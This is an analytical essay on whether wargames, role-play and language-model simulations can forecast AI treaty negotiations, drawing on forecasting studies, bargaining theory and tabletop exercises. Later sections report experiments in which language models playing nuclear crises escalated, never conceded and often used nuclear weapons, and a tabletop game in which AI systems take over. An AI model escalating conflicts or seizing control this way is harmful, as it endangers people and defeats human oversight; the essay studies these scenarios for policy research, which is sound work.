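Some designers invent countries because, as Reddie and colleagues explain in describing one such game, the International Crisis War Game, players tend to caricature places they recognise. But invented names may not be enough. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation that Reddie and colleagues worked on, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map didn't label them that way. Players would identify a fictional AI leader with chip factories and a fictional follower with export complaints at least as easily.

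A more direct remedy is to recruit players from several countries. The organisers of the International Crisis War Game ran it around the world for two years to compare how people from different cultures behaved, according to the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020). An AI exercise could do the same with Chinese groups in both roles. If Chinese players gave China different priorities than American players did, the organisers would learn which American assumptions to distrust. They would still not have the Chinese leadership's view, because scholars who attend such events may not know it or feel free to describe it.

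A game in which Americans play both sides can also be modestly useful, because it can reveal what American officials assume about China and what follows from those assumptions. The officials will bring the same assumptions to real talks. Organisers make a mistake when they present the result as a finding about the Chinese government.

### What nobody in the room would think of

Schelling was arguing for games when he made his best-known remark about them, that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An analyst working alone can motivate himself, study maps and reason carefully, but he can't surprise himself as an opposing team can.

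Schelling insisted that a game needs at least two separate groups, neither of which knows what the other is planning. The groups can then misunderstand, threaten, bargain with and bluff each other in ways that nobody wrote into the scenario. Most of the one-sided tabletop exercises on AI would not count as games by this definition.

Sceptics can turn his remark against him, because it applies to groups as well as individuals. Two teams and a referee who have read the same papers may all miss the same thing. Players negotiating a limit on training compute in 2021 might well have overlooked the possibility that developers would later improve models by using much more compute after the initial training. They could have negotiated the limit carefully and never noticed the gap. Levine feared that gaming makes such blind spots worse, because people come to see the scenario they have just played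 as more likely than the ones they haven't.

Schelling offered a partial answer by comparing a strategic idea to a face hidden in a drawing. The person who drew the face can't judge how hard it is to find, so they have to show the drawing to someone else. Likewise, a designer who sees an obvious loophole in a draft treaty could give the draft to a new group and see whether they find it. If five groups miss the loophole, real negotiators may miss it too. This is a good use of an exercise, but it only works for loopholes that someone already knows about.

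Jones defended scenarios on more practical grounds. He proposed starting from today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment, since old quarrels such as the one over Cyprus tend to last. He admitted this was imperfect but thought it better than refighting the last war. In AI, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing will probably last, but nobody can describe tomorrow's equipment with much confidence. Jones later advised setting scenarios between six months and two years ahead, so that players would still find the situation familiar, but a single turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years.

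Games have sometimes predicted events better than policymakers did. War on the Rocks reports that American games about Vietnam repeatedly pointed to a long war, even as the players, situation and design changed. In 1962 the team playing the communist side was prepared to take years to win, and thought the American side mainly wanted to avoid losing. That agreement across different games is more impressive than one lucky forecast. But the games made people take seriously a danger they could already imagine in 1962. Their success is weaker evidence that games can reveal dangers none of the players could have described.

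### Few runs and closed records

Suppose a quarter of the treaties in a game normally collapse, but half collapse when the facilitator invites each team to cheat in secret. Even with an effect this large, a researcher would need about 58 treaties in each group, or 116 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it by ordinary statistical standards. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games, and many of those produced no treaty.

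League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote the review that criticised analytic wargames for small, uncontrolled runs. Their own test shows how easily such runs mislead. In a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by language models, the countries avoided war until League and Dawson told one of them to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to the use of nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had found frequent nuclear use, but their games differed from this one in at least two ways, and a few runs could not establish which difference mattered. In a negotiation exercise, a role instruction such as "your government badly wants a deal" might have just as large an effect.

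Repeating the exercise does not solve everything. Jones observed that players who stay for a whole series learn from each game, while new players bring different ideas and make strict comparison impossible. In Lawfare, Reddie and Goldblum argue that designers mostly build wargames to describe events or find correlations, so the games are unsuited to showing cause and effect. The researcher David Banks writes in *Wargaming research* that many professionals consider wargaming an "art" and therefore impossible to evaluate systematically, although governments and companies spend tens of millions of dollars a year on it.

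Outsiders often can't check the results either. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that academic games publish their design and data so that others can repeat them, while defence games generally do not. Secrecy can also damage the exercise. Kollars and Schechter argue in *Pathologies of obfuscation* that because knowledge about cyber weapons is split among separate groups, designers struggle to write scenarios, players struggle to understand one another, and the data are less usable. AI exercises are likely to have the same problem. The US government's process for deciding which frontier models it wants to test is classified, so a designer without clearance has to invent the threshold, and one with clearance may be unable to publish the game.

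Controlled exercises are nevertheless possible. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a US–China crisis game about a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had much or little training, which made four versions. Every team had the same three priorities from the president, in the same order, and filled in surveys before and after the game. The researchers could compare decisions across versions and look at the players' backgrounds. But the players took the American side and recommended responses to a crisis, without bargaining with a Chinese team.

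Designers often accept this limitation to keep an exercise controlled. A scripted opponent behaves the same way each time, which makes the data easy to compare. A live opponent makes counter-offers, and after two of these, each group is in a different negotiation.

### What better design can cure

Defenders sometimes answer these objections by saying that games do not predict. Jones wrote that free-form gaming is "not a device for the confident prediction" of future events. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say that games are better at explaining why something happened than at forecasting it, and tell designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott is not satisfied with this answer, and she has a point. If an exercise correctly identifies what makes players reject a treaty, it should help researchers estimate how likely a similar rejection is in real life. If it doesn't help at all,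 it is hard to see what it has explained about governments. Someone who warns that verification will be the main obstacle to an AI treaty is making a prediction and has to defend it as one.

Several of the faults are fairly easy to fix. Organisers can hide which turn is the last, let companies and legislatures refuse a deal, put Chinese players on the Chinese team, and publish the role instructions and results. They can also write down how referees will decide disputed moves. Tecott notes that referees often work under time pressure and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go.

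The remedies conflict with one another, however. Reddie and colleagues describe a "trilemma" in which a game's analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement compete. Adding a Congress, three agencies and a chip industry makes a negotiation more realistic, but it also gives players more options, so the exercise needs more runs before a pattern means anything. A simpler exercise is easier to repeat but may bore participants, who then choose carelessly. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that designers should stop adding rigour where it starts to spoil the players' experience. That is sensible for training, but not for an exercise meant to tell a government what its rival will accept.

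Better design and more runs can't close some gaps between exercises and real bargaining. Players don't have to live with a bad treaty, and an exercise can't include an idea nobody has had or negotiating limits that leaders have told no one. Researchers can only find out how much these gaps matter by comparing what players did with what governments did in the same dispute.

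## Do role-players act as governments do?

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, used a series of real disputes to test whether role-players decide as the real parties would. Most of the disputes involved unions and companies rather than governments.

Green (2002) opens *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* with a case from the New Zealand electricity industry. In 1999 the government split what remained of its state generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its own executives play the managers of the new companies in simulated trading. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected of real traders that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". Because people tend to remember the forecasts that came true, Green set up a proper test.

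### Eight real conflicts

Green took six real conflicts, disguised the names in most of them, and listed decisions that the parties to each might have made. Three kinds of forecaster received the same material. Unaided judges, mostly students, read it and chose the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one of the 558 game theorists Green approached did the same, drawing on their training.

The remaining participants, also mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each player read a single role and adopted it before reading about the situation. In the sessions that Green ran himself, the players put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and bargained, usually for half an hour to an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If time ran out, the players wrote down what they thought the group would have decided.

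The role-players matched the real decision in 64 per cent of their forecasts, the game theorists in 37 per cent and the unaided judges in 28 per cent. Picking options at random would have matched it in 27 per cent.

In one of the six cases, the players were board members of a drug company deciding what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers, so there was no bargaining between opponents. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong 2002) looks separately at the other five cases, in which people with conflicting roles met. The game theorists scored 28 per cent on these, no better than chance, while the role-players scored 61 per cent. Armstrong had collected much of the role-play data in earlier studies, and the case he set aside was the only one in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players. But his reason for setting it aside was fair, and the role-players were well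 ahead even with it included.

The drug company case resembles the one-sided tabletop exercises on AI. Groups playing the board chose the real board's decision 76 per cent of the time, while unaided judges predicted it 34 per cent of the time. A one-sided exercise may therefore predict quite well what its own side will decide.

Commentators on the first study suggested that game theorists might be better at forecasting other kinds of conflict. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion, and he later tested this suggestion. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of types that game theorists had written about forecasting. The table combines these with the five earlier cases in which opponents met. It shows the percentage of forecasts that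 matched the real decision, with the number of role-play groups in brackets.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 (14) |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 (10) |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets, over selling in their shops | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 (12) |
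| Telephone company resisting a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 (10) |
| Steel company managers, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 (17) |
| Employee and manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 (10) |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each group's forecasts to be. The typical guesses favoured the game theorists, with 50 per cent for them and 40 per cent for the role-players.

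A single role-play still produced the wrong decision almost four times in ten. Green got much better forecasts by running each conflict many times and taking the most common decision, which was right in seven of the eight cases. In the takeover, only four groups out of ten reached the most common decision. Many AI exercises, like the students' April talks on nuclear command systems, run only once, so another set of players could easily have reached a different outcome.

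The football case eases an old worry that role-players make deals too readily. The real players' union went on strike for most of the season, and six of the ten groups also ended up with a long strike, so students can reproduce a breakdown as well as a settlement. This is only one case, but it is relevant to AI treaties because failure is a likely result there.

### What the hit rates leave open

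Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green says he cannot show that they are typical. He also looked for other studies comparing the accuracy of these methods on real conflicts and found only his own and Armstrong's, so the evidence for role-play as a predictor comes mostly from two people who worked together.

Only the Euphrates dispute was between governments. In 1975 Syria had dammed the river and begun filling the reservoir, and Iraq was short of water. Both armies were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia called the two sides together. The forecasters had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Nine of the ten role-play groups correctly chose the release of water, but three-quarters of the game theorists and half of the unaided judges did too, so this was one of the easier cases.

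Asking people to choose from a list also makes forecasting easier. Green compiled most of the lists after the conflicts were over, so hindsight could have affected which options he included. In the sessions he ran, he also showed role-players the list beforehand and told them to match their decision to one of the options, which may have given them ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. All the forecasters worked from the same lists, so the role-players' lead over the others is probably real, but their 62 per cent is weak evidence of how they would do without a list. The invented negotiation between a leading and a following AI country had 27 possible packages, so a random guess would be right less than 4 per cent of the time. Real negotiators could also agree on something that nobody had listed.

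The options were also rather coarse. Green asked five people to compare each option with what had happened, and in three of the conflicts most of them thought no option matched completely. In the Euphrates case, one pointed out that the "correct" option implied Syria would release enough water to meet Iraq's needs, which the real decision did not mention. A forecast that two countries will compromise on water is useful even if it leaves out the amount. But in a negotiation over a risk threshold, the delegations may agree early that there should be a limit and then spend months deciding whether to set it at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Green's scoring could not show whether role-players would get the number right.

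The raters also scored, from zero to ten, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. The role-players' choices averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1. This supports the ranking of the methods, since the game theorists still scored lower than the role-players when near misses received partial credit.

Defenders of game theory can reasonably object that Green's studies did not test it at its best. Green found no sign that the theorists had built formal models of the conflicts, and in the first study they spent about 40 minutes on each case and received no payment. He tested how game theorists respond to a problem emailed by a stranger, and a team with months to model an AI treaty might do better. This objection affects only the comparison with game theory, not the role-players' lead over chance and over unaided judges.

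### Imagining the other side

Many people who write about AI treaties try to predict a rival's reaction by imagining themselves in its place, without using role-players. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this method on nine conflicts. They asked 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to consider how each party would see the situation before forecasting what that party would do.

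The experts were right 31 per cent of the time and the university students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, their decisions were right 60 per cent of the time. Green and Armstrong conclude that thinking hard about a conflict is not enough. In a live exchange, one side's offer changes what the other side wants to do next, and a person working alone has to invent every step.

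This casts doubt on single-author "red teams", in which one analyst attacks a proposed treaty from a rival's point of view. One such exercise considered how *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing the development of superintelligent AI, would look from China. An analyst's prediction that Beijing would reject a clause, or accept it in return for chips, deserves about as much weight as the naval students' forecasts. The analyst's stated reasons may make the prediction sound more convincing, but the naval students had presumably thought of reasons too.

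An author who knows China well has an advantage over the naval students, who read short descriptions of assorted conflicts. A red team can also be useful without forecasting anything. If the author notices that a clause would let foreign inspectors copy model weights, readers can check the clause even if the author is bad at imagining Chinese officials. The sensible next step would be to turn the author's account of Chinese interests into role instructions, give them to several groups, and let another delegation argue back.

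An analyst who has to work alone could at least use precedents. In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green also tested "structured analogies", a method in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar past ones. Their forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method. For an AI treaty, the analyst would list earlier agreements on dual-use technology and look at what China did each time, instead of trying to imagine being in China's position.

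### Officials and everyone else

Green's students did well without knowing much about steel plants or nursing. He had no particular reason to think they resembled the real parties, and he found little benefit when he tried to match them more closely to their roles. In eight of the steel company groups, he cast "natural leaders" as the chairman and students who were good with numbers in the financial and planning roles. Five of those eight groups made the right decision, as did five of the nine groups without special casting.

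He also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups of experienced people, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. The student groups typically took between 45 minutes and an hour. The experienced groups still had no agreement when Green stopped them after an hour and a half, although both then predicted the real parties' settlement. Two groups can't establish much, but their slowness fits Susskind's warning that players may be too eager to agree. Professionals may take longer to reach the same settlement, in which case an exercise with students would be a poor guide to how long real talks will last.

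More evidence exists on how officials and ordinary people respond to policy questions. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from experiments on both the public and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Each experiment randomly varied some detail and measured how much people's answers changed. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that the two groups responded differently in only 19, or about 12 per cent.

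Suppose, for example, that adding inspections to a draft AI treaty raises support from 50 to 70 per cent among students and from 20 to 40 per cent among officials. The effect is the same in both groups, so an organiser could learn from the students that inspections help. But the organiser would be wrong to conclude from the students' support that most officials would sign the treaty.

Kertzer also looked at levels of support, using surveys of American foreign policy leaders and the public from 1975 to 2018. Issues that were popular with one group tended to be popular with the other, and the match became much closer once he adjusted for demographic differences. The adjusted correlation was lowest in 1998, at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the difference between officials and other people seems to come from who becomes an official, rather than from what the job does to them.

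Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed the experiments and found that the main result held but had a serious limitation. They set aside 23 comparisons that were placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable. Of the remaining 139, the change to the scenario clearly affected the public in only 28 and the elites in only 30. If a change affects neither group, they will look alike even if they think differently. In 12 of the 28 comparisons where the public clearly responded, the elites responded differently.

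That figure is far less reassuring than Kertzer's 12 per cent, though it probably exaggerates the gap. Cases chosen because one group showed a large effect will include some where chance inflated that effect, and chance will usually not have done the same in the other group. The evidence suggests that officials often respond as other people do, but it isn't safe to assume this for a specific treaty clause. Giving the same draft to a few former officials and a few student groups would be a simple way to check.

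Recruiting officials doesn't solve every problem of realism either. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A former official who plays the president in an exercise might therefore refuse a deal that voters would accept, wrongly expecting them to reject it. Organisers who want to include domestic approval should give the players real polling figures instead of relying on their instincts.

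### Language models as players

Researchers may want to replace human players with language models because people are expensive and hard to schedule, while models can play the same game hundreds of times overnight. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the two using the US–China crisis game about a new AI-enabled weapon. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts who played the same crisis. How the researchers framed the scenario also had a large effect on the models, while differences in people's characters had no meaningful effect. Those models are now old, so the 2024 study is better evidence of how to make the comparison than of how today's models would behave.

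Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models in an experiment published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally an "accident" replaced one side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told it was unintended.

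| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, with no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The percentages are less exact than they look because each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Gemini's 7 per cent is a single game. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, whereas no government has used them in war since 1945.

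The most relevant result for negotiation is that no model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. The models' mildest action was returning to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time. A losing model might reduce its level of violence, but without conceding anything. By contrast, nine out of ten groups of Green's students, playing two dictatorships on the brink of war, had Syria release the water.

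Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the game could also be responsible. Every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or by the final balance between the two sides, so even a compromise acceptable to both countries would have counted as a defeat for one. A government that withdraws from a crisis and avoids a war may think it has done well. The games are therefore poor evidence that models would refuse a reasonable package in treaty talks, where both sides can gain. League and Dawson's border crisis is another reason for caution, because a change of instructions led models from peace to nuclear war.

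The models, especially GPT-5.2, played very differently when there was a deadline. In open-ended games GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of them. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne points out that the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, so he can't be sure how much of the change the deadlines caused.

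The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found that human players take similar gambles near the end of a game. In this respect the models resemble people playing games, but they may not resemble governments. The models were also trained on much human writing about strategy, including the Cold War theories that Payne set out to test. If a model's behaviour fits one of those theories, it may be reproducing its training text, so the match is not independent support for the theory.

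### What many runs can replace

Running one model many times is most useful for questions about the exercise itself. Testing the secret invitation to cheat would require 116 treaties, which models could produce quickly. An organiser could also change one sentence in a role instruction, or the order in which the delegations discuss the issues, and see whether the outcome changes. If a small change in wording determines whether the delegations reach a deal, the organiser should fix the instructions before inviting any people.

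Models can also search a draft treaty for loopholes, such as a way to train a large model without crossing the agreed threshold. A lawyer or an engineer can then check whether each loophole is real.

One model is more like one player than a crowd, however many times it runs. Suppose a model signs a draft treaty in 700 of 1,000 runs. The organiser then knows to within about three percentage points how often that model signs under those instructions. If a second model signs in 400 of its 1,000 runs, the two differ by 30 points, and more runs of either won't show which is closer to what the Chinese government would do. Payne's three models differed in much this way. He also notes that an earlier tournament based on the prisoner's dilemma, with nearly 32,000 decisions, found strikingly similar styles in older models from the same companies. Choosing a model is therefore a bit like choosing whom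 to invite to the exercise.

Running a game many times can also hide the assumptions built into it. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used many computer-generated games and others drawn from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. The players were programs simpler than language models. In each game, parties made binding commitments in a series of two-party deals, as the humanitarian negotiators interviewed for the study often do. One program counted only the immediate gain from a deal. A second was built on the assumption that the outcomes its party favoured would happen anyway, which made it cautious about new commitments. A third was built on the assumption that other parties would harm its own whenever they credibly could, so it aimed to secure progress early.

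None of these strategies was best in every kind of game. The results depended on factors such as how far the parties' interests conflicted and whether a partly met goal was worth anything. An AI agreement could easily contain all-or-nothing goals, since a ban on a dangerous type of model may be worth little if one major country stays out. An organiser who ran ten thousand games without such goals would get precise results about a different kind of negotiation. The programs also knew exactly what every other party wanted, which makes the games a poor model of talks between rivals who hide their priorities.

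In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) explain why it is so hard to check whether AI performs well in foreign policy. The range of possible moves has no clear limit, and negotiators can change the rules. Governments keep some of their preferences private and misrepresent others, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had acted differently. Governments also pursue several aims at once, so people disagree about what counts as success. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects, mainly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy work or a close substitute for it. Governments may have done more evaluations in secret that outsiders can't learn from.

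One recommendation is to test AI on small, well-defined parts of the work and leave people to put the parts together. In a negotiation exercise, that could mean asking a model to compare two drafts or work out which packages a score sheet allows, while people decide what each government would accept.

Researchers could also use Green's method to test models on the larger task. They could give pairs of models the role instructions for disputes that are still going on, record what they agree to, and wait for the real outcomes. The models could not have read the endings during training, and hindsight could not affect the list of options, as it could in most of Green's cases. Groups of people would need to play the same disputes from the same instructions. If the models did no better than unaided judges, organisers would have a good reason to keep paying for human players.

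## Does the assumed value of having no deal decide the result?

However closely players imitate governments, designers have to specify in the role instructions what each side gets if the talks fail. In the invented negotiation between a leading and a following AI country, ending without a deal was worth 55 points to the leader and 50 to the follower. Designers can't measure such values, because they depend on who would win a race for advanced AI, what the winner would gain, and how likely the race is to end in disaster, and experts disagree about all three.

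Suppose the designer gives the leader 70 points for no deal and changes nothing else. Only two of the five acceptable packages remain, worth 75 and 70 points to the leader. Both give the follower 50, the same as no deal, so it has no reason to sign. The middle package, the only one that benefited both sides, gives the leader 65 and is no longer acceptable. If the leader's no-deal value is 80, no acceptable package remains. Two designers who disagree about the leader's chances in a race could therefore run the same exercise with the same players and report opposite results.

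The agenda has a similar effect. With the original values, if the organisers keep chip controls off the agenda, nine packages are left and only one is acceptable. It gives the leader 65 and the follower 50, so again the follower gains nothing. American experts disagree about whether to trade chips for safety at all, but organisers who leave the subject out for that reason almost determine the result.

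Raising only the leader's value is an odd assumption, though, because if the leader expects to win a race at the follower's expense, the follower should expect to do worse. Suppose instead that no deal is worth 80 to the leader and 25 to the follower, which keeps the original total of 105. Two packages are now acceptable, and one of them benefits both sides, giving the leader 85 points and the follower 40. It combines a moderate threshold with an exchange of test results and leaves the chip controls fully in place. A strong leader can therefore still reach an agreement, and on better terms for itself. The problem arises when the leader's value rises without a matching fall in the follower's, which could happen if both governments came to think a race was safer or if each privately expected to win it.

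### Why each side exaggerates

Suppose the true values are again 55 and 50, but each side keeps its own secret. The leader tells a mediator that having no deal is worth 70 to it, and the follower claims 60. No package satisfies both claims, so the talks collapse, although five packages were acceptable to both sides at their true values.

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. If the follower had been honest, the leader's claim of 70 would have left the mediator with nothing better to propose than the package worth 75 to the leader and 50 to the follower, which gives the leader 10 points more than the middle package. The follower's claim of 60 was a form of protection, and if the leader had been honest, it would have ruled out every package except the middle one.

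The political scientist James Fearon used this kind of reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why governments fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. But if each state is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

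They cannot both be right, and rational leaders should know it. By comparing what they know about their forces, they could agree on the real odds and find a settlement. Fearon argues that they often fail to because each state gains by appearing stronger or more determined than it is. In his model, one state announces what it would fight for and the other then decides how much to take. If a tough announcement persuaded the other state to take less, even a state that would never fight would make one, so the other state learns nothing from it.

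Fearon's main example is July 1914. Germany's secretary of state wrote on 18 July that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning, because they knew Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight.

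A government can make its claims more believable by doing something costly that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Fearon points out that such actions can increase the risk of war. In AI talks, a follower that claimed to need no deal could back up the claim by spending heavily on its own chip factories. But the factories would also improve its actual alternative to a deal, which might shrink the bargaining zone.

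Some information is also too valuable to share. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan knew much more about Russian weaknesses in the region than Russia knew about the reformed Japanese army, and it had planned its offensive around that knowledge. An AI company with a secret training method has a similar problem, because the most convincing way to prove its lead would be to reveal the method.

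Exercises can reproduce some of this quite well. If players receive confidential no-deal values, they have the same reasons to bluff as diplomats do, and the organiser can see afterwards which claims were false.

### What no procedure can fix

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in the simplest case, where one seller and one buyer bargain over a single object, no procedure, however well designed, can ensure that the object always ends up with the person who values it more. The proof assumes that each person knows what the object is worth to them but knows only the range and the odds for the other person. The two values are independent, any value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a sale might or might not be worthwhile. It also assumes that both people care only about their average gain, that either can stay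 out if they expect to lose, and that no outsider adds money.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In one of the best possible procedures, both people name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If the seller values the object at $40 and the buyer values it at $60, the seller does best by asking for about $52 and the buyer by offering about $48. They fail to trade, although a sale would have created $20 of value.

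With this procedure, people trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales but only about 16 per cent of the total gain, because the sales they miss are the least valuable ones. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile sale to happen would have to contribute at least about $17 to each negotiation.

Despite the theorem, rational parties with secrets can still reach agreements, and sometimes they can make every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, each equally likely. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile sale. A fixed proposal also works when both sides are sure to gain from it. In the AI example, if everyone knew that having no deal was worth less than 65 to the leader and less than 70 to the follower,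 a mediator could propose the middle package without asking for the exact values.

A treaty on AI also covers several issues, which can change the result. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the analysis to two different assets. If one party owns both, a procedure that always produces the best allocation can exist when the assets are substitutes, meaning that the pair is worth less than the sum of their separate values, but not when they are complements, meaning that the pair is worth more. If each party owns one asset, the results are reversed. This gives some support to issue linkage where each country holds one of two complementary assets. But the model lets the parties pay each other, and governments bargaining over AI may not be able to do that.

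Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, adapt the approach to states that can reject a settlement at any time and go to war. They find that whether war can be ruled out depends heavily on what the states are unsure about. If each is unsure only of the other's costs of fighting, some procedures always avoid war. If they are unsure of their relative strength and the costs of war are fairly low, no procedure based on voluntary agreement can rule war out. What a state would get from fighting depends on its rival's hidden strength but not on its rival's hidden costs.

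By analogy, two governments have an easier problem when each is unsure how much the other fears an AI accident than when they are unsure which of them is ahead. An exercise that shows both teams exactly how far each has progressed removes the second, more dangerous uncertainty. AI talks may also be harder than Fey and Ramsay's crises. In their model, war always does some damage, so both states know that some settlement would be better for both. A government that expects to win an AI race safely may not believe that any treaty would be better for both sides.

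### The same pause, proposed by each side

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran two tabletop exercises that come close to testing the no-deal value. In the group's published scenario, *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Semafor summarises it as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards.

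One player has described both exercises. The first resembled that scenario. The American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected in reality. It led an international agreement to pause. Without a deal, the United States would probably have won the race while accepting some risk that AI would take over, so China was happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. When China tried a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

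In the second exercise, the AI systems won easily. China was the cautious and competent government, and it would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. The other players acted as they expected the real companies, European governments and safety researchers to act. China again had less computing power and international influence than the United States, and it had nothing to offer the Americans and their leading company if they did not care about the risk of a takeover.

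In the terms of the scored example, the American no-deal value in the second game was higher than the value of any package China could offer. A leader that expects to win anyway gains little from the follower's promise to stop its own research. In the first game, the leader wanted the pause, and its strong alternative to a deal gave everyone else a reason to agree.

These are only two games, recounted by one participant who does not say which role they played. The designers decided in advance who was ahead and who was cautious. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China very little time. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have been bolder and wanted to try again with an earlier push for a deal. The late start may explain the failure just as well as China's weak position does.

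The value of having no deal can also change during a game, which a score sheet with one fixed number for it cannot reflect. In the second exercise, missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. A month of Taiwan's chip production then equalled a much larger share of the remaining computing power, so whoever could secure that production had a better alternative to a deal than before the strikes.

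### RAND's models of the race

A designer could try to calculate the no-deal value from a model of the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, offers a simple one. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). That country gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

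A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, the race is a coordination game, in which each country does better by matching the other's pace, whether baseline or accelerated.

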